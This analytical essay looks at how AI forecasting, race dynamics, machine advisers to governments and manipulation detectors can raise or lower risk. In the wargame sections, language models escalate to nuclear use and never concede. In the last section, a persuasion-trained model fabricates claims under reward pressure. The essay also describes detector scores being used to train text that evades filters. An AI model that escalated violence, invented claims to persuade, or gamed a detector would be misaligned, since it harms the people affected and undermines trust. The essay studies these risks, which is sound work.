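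Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging how decisive a race is by how certain people are that progress will be fast. In 2023 they warned that excitement about language models could add needless risk, because experts thought AI that could do every job was still decades away. But in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that many people now expect AI as capable as the best humans within a decade. If the excitement was largely justified, the race is probably more decisive than it looked in 2023, and publishing who is ahead is more likely to do harm.

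Critics of forecasting worry most that forecasts bring more money into AI, and neither model covers this effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each state's budget in advance and list this as a limitation of their model. The models can therefore show when developers take less care, but not when they spend more.

Both models also assume that every precaution slows a team down. A reader in the online discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world. Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3 shows that some safety work does slow developers down. But few customers would buy an agent that might attack other companies while doing its job, so a developer has to do some safety work to have a product. The more that safety work helps developers sell their products, the less dangerous the race is.

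In the models, everyone also agrees on how likely a disaster is. In practice, a company may take few precautions because it doesn't believe in the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a similar case, in which one state minds a disaster less than the other does, and find that the more cautious state lowers its own safety in response.

Enmity is easier to recognize in the AI industry. Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that its staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". According to the researcher, they believed that no rival would act as responsibly as they would. That belief makes losing look very bad, and if each laboratory holds it about the others, each has a reason to cut corners. The account comes from one person who had just left in protest, so it may be unfair to many of the staff who remain.

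### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI, the group that attacked Firefox with GLM-5.3, began in 2022 as a forecasting organization. In its launch post, *Announcing Epoch*, the group promised to clarify when and how AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The founders hoped to help grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers make better decisions. They had already published data on the computing power used to train more than 100 models.

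After *The Economist* used the group's work in an article called "The blessings of scale", one commenter feared that getting people excited about ever larger models could do harm. The reply was that big companies already had huge incentives to build them, so talking about the trend was unlikely to make them invest much more. A member of the group added that it had dropped projects or cut information from articles at least three times, partly to avoid drawing attention to a topic.

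In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Epoch researcher Ege Erdil and former Epoch researcher Matthew Barnett joined him, according to Dyos's *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* (2025). Mechanize described its potential market as the roughly $60 trillion a year that the world's workers earn. It planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data from which AI could learn whole jobs.

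Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic quoted by Dyos saw the announcement as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into the development of the most advanced models. In *You Better Mechanize*, a review of the reaction, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the new company as a turn away from the founders' earlier work at a safety organization. Some critics argued that people who are worried about AI can't work with people who aren't if those people use what they learn to profit from the boom.

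Epoch's defenders replied that it had set out to understand AI progress and had never promised to slow it down, and that the founders of Mechanize had openly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for some time. Jaime Sevilla, who still runs Epoch, said that its staff held a range of views. He had become more skeptical of AI risk as he learned more, and he favored faster development partly so that older relatives could benefit. An Epoch employee argued that the safety community would be in a bad position if it relied only on forecasts by committed advocates. This is a strong point, since a forecaster whose colleagues want a particular answer is more likely to find it.

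In October, the founders defended themselves in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argued that AI able to replace workers entirely is inevitable, because it will be so much more useful than tools that only assist them. They concluded that people can choose only whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so. Kulveit replied in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that this ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Drago argued in *Technocalvinism* that people can still choose which technologies to develop first.

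The founders say full automation is coming, but they admit that they can affect when. An extra five years could give governments time to write laws and researchers time to make AI safer, so speeding up automation could do harm even if it is certain to come.

The episode shows that people moved from a forecasting group to a company that wants faster AI. It is much weaker evidence that the forecasts sped anyone up. The three founders might well have started the company without working at Epoch, and any developer could read Epoch's public data without hiring its researchers. If Epoch's work helped Mechanize, it was more likely through experience building tests of AI ability, because developers can train models on such tests.

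Nobody seems to have measured whether any forecast increased investment in AI. This would be hard to measure because forecasts and investment respond to the same events. When a company releases a surprisingly strong model, forecasters bring their dates forward and investors spend more in the same month, even if the investors never read the forecasts. A researcher could look for forecasts that changed without a new model, or for company documents that cite a forecast. The 2022 reply to Epoch's critic is plausible for large AI companies, which have their own data and forecasters. It is less convincing for governments, which knew less about AI and had more to learn from a public forecast.

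### How talk of a race can start one

The clearest example of forecasting research reaching a government is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner. According to Sevilla, the essays relied heavily on Epoch's work. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States must stay ahead of China in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of thinking. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the essays have reportedly been influential in US policy circles. Later in 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The timing suggests that the essays may have influenced the commission, but it might have reached that view without them, and Aschenbrenner might have written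 them without Epoch's data. Sevilla said that *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, also relied on Epoch's work. It predicts a race between the United States and China but does not recommend one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the reasoning behind such calls as a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever its rival does, so its beliefs about the rival's plans don't affect its choice. Yet both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

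They reject this picture because racing is dangerous even for the winner. A country that rushes is more likely to lose control of its own AI, and its rivals might start a war to stop it. Suppose, then, that racing alone is worth only 2 instead of 4. A country does best to hold back if its rival holds back (a payoff of 3 instead of 2) and to race if its rival races (2 instead of 0), so the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. If American officials wrongly conclude that China is racing, they may start a crash program, which would give China a good reason to start one too.

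Rendall and colleagues think the United States risks making this mistake. They say many Americans believe a race has already begun, and quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They say China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They want the United States to improve safety on its own and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race.

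Rendall and colleagues' argument depends on reading the Chinese government's intentions, which is difficult from outside. Chinese companies such as Z.ai compete hard, but an American official may not be able to tell competition for customers from a state program to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues could answer that this uncertainty is a reason to avoid provocative talk.

A forecast of when AGI will arrive supports only one of the beliefs that make a government want to race, which is that AGI is possible soon. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of racing also believe that AGI would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly which country that is, and that another country is already racing or soon will be. Forecasters can't prevent people from combining a date with these other beliefs, but they can avoid encouraging it, for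 instance by not presenting figures on American and Chinese computing power as a measure of who is winning.

### Forecasts as a basis for agreements

The two race models leave out agreements, in which shared information can be useful. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the international agency that inspects nuclear programs, models a deal between a leader and a rival that is behind. The rival gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcement because each side does better by keeping it. If leading is very valuable, the deal works only for some sizes of the gap between them, so negotiators need a reasonable estimate of that gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly, as a deal in which countries that know they would lose a weapons race accept help with peaceful nuclear technology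 instead.

Being behind does not necessarily make a developer reckless, although it has that effect on the weak teams in the Armstrong model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, a state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. This holds when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state behind is not very capable.

Measurements can also warn the public and regulators. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how likely tests of AI systems are to provide such a warning. A test can show only that a system is at least as dangerous as the hardest task it has passed. The chance that tests show a system has crossed a given level of danger is 1 − *e*^(−*rd*), where *e* is a mathematical constant (about 2.718), *d* is how far the system has already gone past the level, and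 *r* is how thoroughly the tests cover that range. If *r* and *d* are both 1, the chance is 63%. With half as much testing, it is 39%, so a government relying on the tests would probably find out later.

Bova and colleagues found that competition between developers can stop the build-up of testing or keep the people in charge from acting on the results. A race may therefore damage forecasting while forecasting encourages the race. This is a reason to invest in tests before competition gets worse, and to fund some of them independently of the companies being tested.

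### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an agreement based on a measurement of AI progress. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise a limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

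Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. If the model gives a 25% probability to each word that actually comes next, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Raising that probability to 50% lowers its perplexity to 2. Developers improve perplexity mainly during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text.

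An advantage of this measure is that it can show acceleration early. Eight days before the proposal, OpenAI had published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a record of its models' pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In its post, OpenAI also raised the possibility that AI itself could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. That prospect can warn regulators, but it may also prompt rival laboratories to hurry.

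Four days after the proposal, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on the same measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, because a laboratory that had reached the limit could still make its model more capable through practice after pretraining, without improving its predictions.

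A limit on perplexity would not necessarily have stopped Z.ai from training GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks. The limit might slow the progress that is easiest to measure while laboratories put more effort into skills such as hacking. An agreement could combine a perplexity limit with tests of what finished models can do, but laboratories can game those tests too.

A limit would also give laboratories, which normally want high test scores, a reason to make their models look worse than they are, for example by leaving out of training the kind of text that the test uses. A fair comparison would need the same secret text for every laboratory, and probably an outside body to run the test. OpenAI's published record can't serve this purpose because it measures how well the models predict OpenAI's own code.

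By publishing their figures, the two companies also learned more about each other's progress. In the Emery-Xu model, that is dangerous if the two are close and a company with a small lead nearly always wins. Publishing could be worth the risk if the figures lead to a limit that both companies accept, but in early December the limit was still a proposal.

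## Machine forecasters as advisers to governments and armed forces

AI systems also forecast events such as elections and wars. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped in 2021 that such systems would help leaders avoid dangerous misunderstandings. Five years later, the best machine forecasters do about as well as professional human forecasters on ordinary questions. But a government with a good forecaster might frighten its rivals or come to believe it can win a war.

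### How a machine forecaster works

A machine forecaster is usually a general AI model inside a program that guides it through the research, as the blogger Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). If an official asks whether two warring countries will sign a ceasefire by June 1, the program searches the news, summarizes what it finds, and prompts the model for a probability. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for these programs, called bots, publishes the instructions it gives its own. The model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be yes, and one way it could be no. It must also lean toward the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

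A single answer can be far off by chance, so many forecasting bots query a model several times, or query several models, and combine the answers. If five runs give 12%, 15%, 15%, 20% and 40%, the median (the middle value) is 15%, and the 40% does not affect it.

After June 1, Metaculus scores the forecast by the probability it gave to what happened. To compare two teams on a yes-or-no question, it divides one team's probability by the other's, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. If the bots gave 15% and the human team gave 10%, the bots win by 41 points if the countries sign and lose by 6 points if they don't. Forecasters do best on average under this rule by giving the probability they believe.

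### How accurate the bots are

In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That is like giving a 50.13% probability to events that happened when the bots gave them 50%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, which is like giving 61% instead of 50%.

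In the spring 2026 tournament the professionals led by 1.25 points over 99 questions. This was a statistical tie, but it doesn't prove that the teams are equal, because the data fit anything from a professional lead of about 5 points to a bot lead of about 2. The ten bots in the summer team were the best of 274. All 274 combined trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a government that buys a forecaster without checking its record could get much worse advice than the best bots give.

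The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate test. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, a company that sells their predictions, argues in *Not So Fast* that AI models have not equaled its forecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cites Metaculus as reporting that professionals had won every tournament by a large margin, but that is not true of either 2026 tournament.

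Governments need answers to harder questions than the ones in these tests. A typical Metaculus question is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. There are hundreds of such questions a year, and each has an answer within months, while wars between major powers are too rare for anyone to build up a record of predicting them. Governments also need conditional forecasts, such as whether a neighbor will withdraw its troops if they send warships. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. They are hard to score because a government either sends the ships or doesn't, and nobody learns what would have happened otherwise.

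### How a shared forecast could prevent a war

Even the winner of a war loses lives and money, so two governments could usually both do better by agreeing on a settlement without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that they sometimes fail to agree partly because each government knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that the other doesn't, and has reasons to mislead the other about them.

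Suppose a northern and a southern country both claim a gas field worth $100 billion. A war would give the winner the whole field but cost each side $20 billion. The north thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, so war is worth 0.8 × 100 − 20 = $60 billion to it, and it won't accept a smaller share. The south puts its own chance at 70%, so it wants at least $50 billion. Together they want at least $110 billion, which is more than the field is worth.

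Now suppose both countries trust a forecast that gives the north a 55% chance of winning. The north would settle for anything above $35 billion and the south for anything above $25 billion, so any split that gives the north between $35 billion and $75 billion is better for both than war. The two countries don't have to agree completely, because with these costs a deal is possible as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to less than 140%. Even a wrong forecast could prevent the war, as long as both countries believed it.

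Fearon uses the 1904 war between Russia and Japan as an example of a war caused by private information. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia didn't believe Japan would dare to fight. Japan's estimate was better because its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian forces in the region. Japan could not use this knowledge to get a better deal, since Russia had no reason to believe an unproven claim, and proof would have revealed Japan's plans.

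A machine forecaster would probably not have prevented that war. Most European observers also expected Russia to win, so a system that relied on newspapers would have made the Russians more confident. In principle, two governments could share their secrets with a neutral forecaster that revealed only the odds, but each would have a reason to give it exaggerated figures.

Public forecasts could help more when governments have the same facts and still disagree. Fearon mentions that nationalism can make leaders too optimistic, and that analysts can reach different conclusions because war is complicated. He considers both plausible but leaves them out of his theory, which explains how fully rational leaders could end up fighting. A forecaster with a good public record could reduce both kinds of disagreement, if leaders listened to it.

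Governments can agree on each side's odds of winning and still go to war because one of them misjudges how willing the other is to fight. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Such warnings had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to give them even if it was bluffing.

An accurate forecast can cause a war. Suppose both countries learn that the south's chance of winning will fall from 60% now to 20% in five years. The south knows that the north could then demand far more of the field. The north can promise not to, but nothing forces it to keep the promise, so the south may prefer to fight now. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it can lead to war between countries that agree about everything, including the forecast.

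### When only one side has the forecast

A private forecast can prevent a war by correcting its owner's overconfidence. If the north alone lowers its estimated chance of winning from 80% to 55%, it will settle for $35 billion. The south still wants $50 billion, but the field is worth enough to cover both demands.

A private forecast can also rule out a settlement that both sides would otherwise have accepted. Suppose a northern and a southern country dispute something worth $100 billion, and a war would cost each of them $20 billion. If each thinks it has an even chance of winning, each would settle for $30 billion or more. The north then buys a system that finds the southern army's weak points in satellite images, and raises its estimate to 95%. It now wants at least $75 billion while the south still wants at least $30 billion, so no split satisfies both, even if the north's new estimate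 is exactly right. The north could show the south its evidence to persuade it to accept less, but the south could then fix the weak points.

No country is likely to stay ahead for long in forecasting ordinary questions. Alexander estimated in November that general models like ChatGPT were only about six months behind specialized forecasters. A longer lead would have to come from secret data, which governments are least willing to share.

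### How a forecaster could push rivals toward war

The fear starts with one state gaining faster or better judgment than its rival. This step has some historical support, since Japan's better intelligence contributed to the war of 1904, though that advantage came from spies. Governments have been interested in machine forecasting for some time. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored forecasting tournaments from 2011 and later a competition to combine human and machine forecasts. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that defense ministries and intelligence agencies are exploring AI to find patterns in intelligence and plan for possible crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the US military's European Command might give a model data on Russian troop movements and ask it for ways to deter an attack.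 These examples show interest in such uses, but not that governments rely on them.

When a government adopts a machine forecaster, its rival has to guess what the system is for. A system that predicts where an enemy will attack can also show where the enemy is weak. The rival can photograph missile sites from space, but it can't see what officials ask a forecaster. Germany's dismissal of the Russian warnings in 1914 shows how badly governments can misread each other's intentions. The claim that they would also misread the use of a forecaster rests on argument alone.

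Next, each side gives its own people less time to decide. If the north can plan a response in an hour, the south may feel that it can't take a day, and so hand more of the work to machines. Payne cites scholars who argue that this could undermine the careful signaling that keeps nuclear rivals from war. He also cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats may be more believable when automated systems back them, because people then have less control. If so, a government would have a reason to take people out of the decision.

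*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI may still shape the assessments and options those people receive. A president with ten minutes to decide and only one machine's list of options would keep that promise but have little control over the decision.

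Fearon's model shows how the last step, from haste to war, could work. If attacking first gives no advantage and the two countries are evenly matched, any split that gives the north between $30 billion and $70 billion of the gas field can keep the peace. If whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time, each country needs at least $45 billion to have no reason to attack, so only splits that give the north between $45 billion and $55 billion work. At 75%, each needs at least $55 billion, so any split gives at least one country a reason to attack. Both would still prefer a fair split to war, but neither could trust the other not to attack.

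A forecaster could increase the advantage of attacking first by finding targets, but it could also reduce that advantage, and make war less likely, by warning of an attack. Fearon doubts that this advantage often starts a war by itself. He finds that even in July 1914, when leaders had extreme views about the benefits of striking first, these concerns came up late in the crisis. He thinks they made the crisis more dangerous because, once the range of possible settlements was narrow, a few military moves were enough to commit both sides.

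### Crises played by language models

Researchers can't run real nuclear crises as experiments, so they have language models act them out. In the best-known early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models make military and diplomatic decisions for fictional countries while another model worked out the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models in that study, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than aggressive ones, but most of the models occasionally turned to violence or nuclear weapons. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar results in 12 newer models.

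Those studies do not show whether people would have done better. Payne reports that when Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, the models were significantly more aggressive.

Payne then had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, the two models playing assessed the situation and forecast each other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made an action more aggressive than the one the model had chosen.

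Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. Eight of the 30 available actions involved giving something up, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Real leaders sometimes do, as when Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 by withdrawing Soviet missiles.

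GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. It was restrained in the four games without one and lost them all. In the eight games that ended on a fixed turn, it won six and typically went as far as threatening strategic nuclear strikes. This is the closest the simulations come to testing the fear about shorter decision times, but it is a loose test, because a fixed final turn gives the loser a reason to gamble rather than cutting a leader's time to think, as a fast rival would. Payne also notes that the games with deadlines had different storylines from the others, which might explain some of the change.

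The forecasts in these games are more relevant to machine advisers. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of its rival's next move were off by an average of 85 points on a scale where tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. GPT-5.2's were off by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Under a deadline, forecasts could be badly wrong when accuracy mattered most. On the final turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive because GPT-5.2 had often failed to carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war.

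Gemini wrongly expected its rival to keep behaving as it had before. The Metaculus instructions to lean toward the status quo could lead a real forecaster to make the same mistake. The advice improves scores on most questions, but leaders need a forecast most when a rival is about to change its behavior.

Jensen and colleagues used a simpler test with many more questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them crises in which a nuclear-armed country had to choose between restraint, conventional force and nuclear force. Eight models, again including GPT-5.2, answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

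These rates are far below Payne's, partly because the two studies count differently. Payne's percentages count a model that uses a nuclear weapon on one turn of a 20-turn game the same as one that does so on every turn. Long games probably also lead to more aggression than single questions, because each side keeps responding to the other's last move. So neither figure is a good estimate of how often a model would recommend a nuclear attack in a real crisis.

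The models also gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A forecaster handles this variation by taking the median of many runs. An official who asks once sees only one of the answers, and one who wants to look tough can keep asking until the model recommends a tough response.

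On average, models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some countries threaten nuclear use earlier than others. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

Simulations like these can't show how likely a real war is, because the models played leaders or recommended actions, while a real adviser would work with human officials who could question or ignore it. Governments could still learn from testing the exact system they plan to buy, including its instructions and data, and from having their own officers answer the same questions. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, so their study can't show whether experienced officers would be more consistent.

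## Grover and other detectors of manipulative text

A detector of manipulative text can help a manipulator directly, unlike a machine forecaster, which does harm only through the governments that use it or fear it. The detector's score can also guide someone trying to write such text. The best-known case is Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built in 2019 to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it.

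### How Grover wrote and detected fake news

In 2019, people still wrote most online disinformation by hand. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, expected propagandists to switch to language models and wanted a defense ready before they did. They trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news websites. It learned to write any part of an article (website, date, authors, headline or text) from the other parts. Given the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism" and the name of a real newspaper, Grover would write the article in that newspaper's style.

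The team paid people to rate how trustworthy articles seemed, on a scale of 1 to 3. Articles from propaganda websites averaged 2.19, while articles Grover wrote from the same headlines and other details averaged 2.42. Grover's imitations of ordinary news were rated lower than the originals, so it made only the propaganda seem more trustworthy. The raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is mostly a matter of style, and did not say whether they believed it.

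The team then adapted Grover to tell machine-written articles from human ones, using 5,000 examples of each. It classified 92% of articles correctly on a test where guessing would get half right. The best other detectors reached 73% according to the abstract, but 70% in the paper's detailed results.

The team suggests that Grover leads because a generator leaves traces that a similar model can find. To keep its text fluent, Grover never used the least likely words, which together make up about 4% of the probability at each step. If a person uses such words 4% of the time, the chance of writing 100 words without one is 0.96^100, or about 2%. A long article without any probably came from a machine. A detector built from the same model ranks words in nearly the same way, so it can detect when the least likely ones are missing.

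This advantage depended on knowing the generator. When the detector had seen only a few articles from the largest version of Grover, it did no better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller version raised its accuracy to about 78%. Grover also detected whether a machine wrote an article, not whether the article was true. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that it judged patterns in the wording without checking evidence, and they wanted people to review the articles it flagged. This limitation matters more now that many honest writers use AI.

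### The release of Grover

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its model GPT-2, calling it too dangerous to release. That June the Grover team published its code and smaller models, put a demonstration online, and gave the largest model to more than 30 research teams that applied for it. A hobbyist's blog post, *Testing The Limits of Grover The Neural Fake News Detector*, described the demonstration as "a bit like getting a back door" to the withheld GPT-2. In September the team let anyone download the largest model, reasoning that other groups had already published large models.

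Rowan Zellers, then a doctoral student, defended the release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He argued that Grover's articles were not good enough to do much damage and that a propagandist would need a lot of human labor to keep them on message. He added that withholding the model would not stop a serious adversary, who could train a bigger one, since the largest Grover had cost only about $35,000. He also argued that defenders needed the model because it was the best detector of its own text. Zellers admitted that checking every applicant was slow and that the team had made up its rules alone, and he called on the field to agree on common ones.

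The argument about cost works for governments but not for a small-time fraudster, who might not have had $35,000 or the skill to spend it well. Since similar models soon appeared, the release probably gave such people a few months' head start at most. The benefit to defenders didn't last long either, because a detector that is best at recognizing its own text is much less useful when a propagandist can choose among dozens of models.

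### How well detectors work now

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors of machine-written text, each set to wrongly flag only 1% of unaltered human writing. The detectors caught between 21% and 74% of the machine-written documents. For eight of the nine, detection depended more on which model wrote the text than on any attempt to disguise it. Short texts caused the most false accusations, and at the same setting one detector wrongly flagged 61% of human-written passages of 50 words.

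Recognizing persuasion is a separate problem, since people and machines both write persuasive text. For *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had four language models rewrite persuasive news articles, diplomats' posts and online debates, producing Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 texts in six languages. Four models then classified texts as persuasive or not. They did better when the rewriting was unconstrained or meant to strengthen the persuasion. When it was meant to make the persuasion subtler, their scores on the English texts fell by 20% on average, and the other languages showed the same pattern.

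The scores combine the share of persuasive texts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On English news, GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell from 0.74 on the human originals to 0.40 on the subtle versions, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell only from 0.76 to 0.65. Half the texts were persuasive, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.67. On the online debates, none of the four detectors did noticeably better than 0.67, even on the human originals.

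These detectors were general models given no examples, and none is recent, so a newer or specially trained one might do better. The drop in detection may also overstate the problem, since some of the subtle versions may have been harder to detect because they contained less persuasion. Annotators found nearly all of a sample of the texts persuasive, but Modzelewski and colleagues did not measure whether the subtle versions still changed anyone's mind.

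### Why most flags can be wrong

Manipulative items are usually rare, which makes detectors look much better in tests than in use. Suppose a detector catches 90% of manipulative items and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 100 of a platform's 10,000 posts are manipulative, the detector catches 90 of them but also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 15% of its 585 flags are correct.

In a test where half the items are manipulative, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct on the platform, its false-flag rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%. The best detector in Shill and Nandi's test caught 74% of machine-written documents at a 1% false-flag rate. If one document in 100 were machine-written, about 43% of its flags would be correct.

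Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MentalManip*, had GPT-4 search film dialogues for mental manipulation. The researchers read 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and found that only 464 (34%) were manipulative. The flags were still useful. The researchers trained a second model on the 1,378 corrected examples, used it to pick the most likely cases from everything GPT-4 had flagged, and had people label those. A platform can likewise send flagged posts to moderators, but deleting them automatically would do a lot of damage.

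### Disagreement in the data

Detectors learn from examples that people have labeled, and the people often disagree. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, had professionals mark 18 propaganda techniques, such as using emotionally loaded words and answering criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy, in 451 articles. The researchers had earlier found in a trial that ordinary readers rarely recognized propaganda for views they shared. The professionals also agreed poorly at first, at about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed each case with a third person to settle on the final 7,485 passages. A later competition, *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), used a larger set of 536 articles.

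For conversations, Wang and colleagues had students label 4,000 film dialogues for manipulation and for 11 techniques, such as intimidation and shaming. Agreement was moderate, which they expected for such a subjective judgment. Film characters may not manipulate each other the way real people do, so *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) used reality shows, where several people may be involved. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) added 5,000 dialogues from web videos, including hesitations and interruptions.

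A manipulator probably learns little from reading such collections, since films and news are public and the techniques are old. Collections of persuasive text are more useful for training models. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained models on exercises built from published records of people persuading each other, and even small models became significantly more persuasive.

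Researchers differ in how much they release. Modzelewski and colleagues openly published their texts, code and instructions. *Cultivating Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Multimodal Manipulation Detection* (2026), which studies doctored images and text, withholds its method of making the fakes and shares the data only with vetted researchers who sign an agreement. They can lose access if they misuse it. Both choices seem reasonable. The instructions behind Persuaficial are ordinary requests that any chatbot user could think of, so hiding them would have protected nobody. A working process for producing realistic fakes, however, would save a forger considerable effort.

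### From filter to reward signal

A platform can use a detector's score as a filter, for example by sending every post that scores above 0.8 out of 1 to a moderator. An attacker can use the same score as a reward signal, rewarding low scores to get text past the filter or high scores to make the text more manipulative. Experiments have shown that this works, at least for getting text past detectors.

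A detector too unreliable to filter posts may still be good enough to train a text generator. A platform that deletes all 585 flagged posts removes 495 harmless ones, whereas a trainer can tolerate individual mistakes because many of them average out. The rarity of manipulative posts also matters less, because the trainer can choose which texts to compare. Suppose a generator writes one manipulative draft and one harmless draft, and the detector from the example scores both. The chance that it flags only the manipulative draft is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, and the chance that it flags only the harmless one is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. When it flags just one draft, it is right 99% of the time, compared with 15% of the time when it flags a post on the platform.

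The calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are random, but real detectors make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a generator trained on their scores learns to exploit them. If a detector treats exclamation marks as a sign of manipulation, a generator rewarded for low scores may drop the exclamation marks and stay just as manipulative. A generator rewarded for high scores may add them everywhere, which would raise its scores but probably put readers off. A flawed score is therefore more useful for evading a detector than for learning to manipulate people.

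Developers can use a score to make models less manipulative, and they run into the same problem. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small models to play the prosecutor in historical London criminal trials and persuade a simulated juror. When the training rewarded only the change in the juror's opinion, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. When the researchers had another model look for 11 manipulative tactics and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each one it found, the number of tactics per case fell by more than half.

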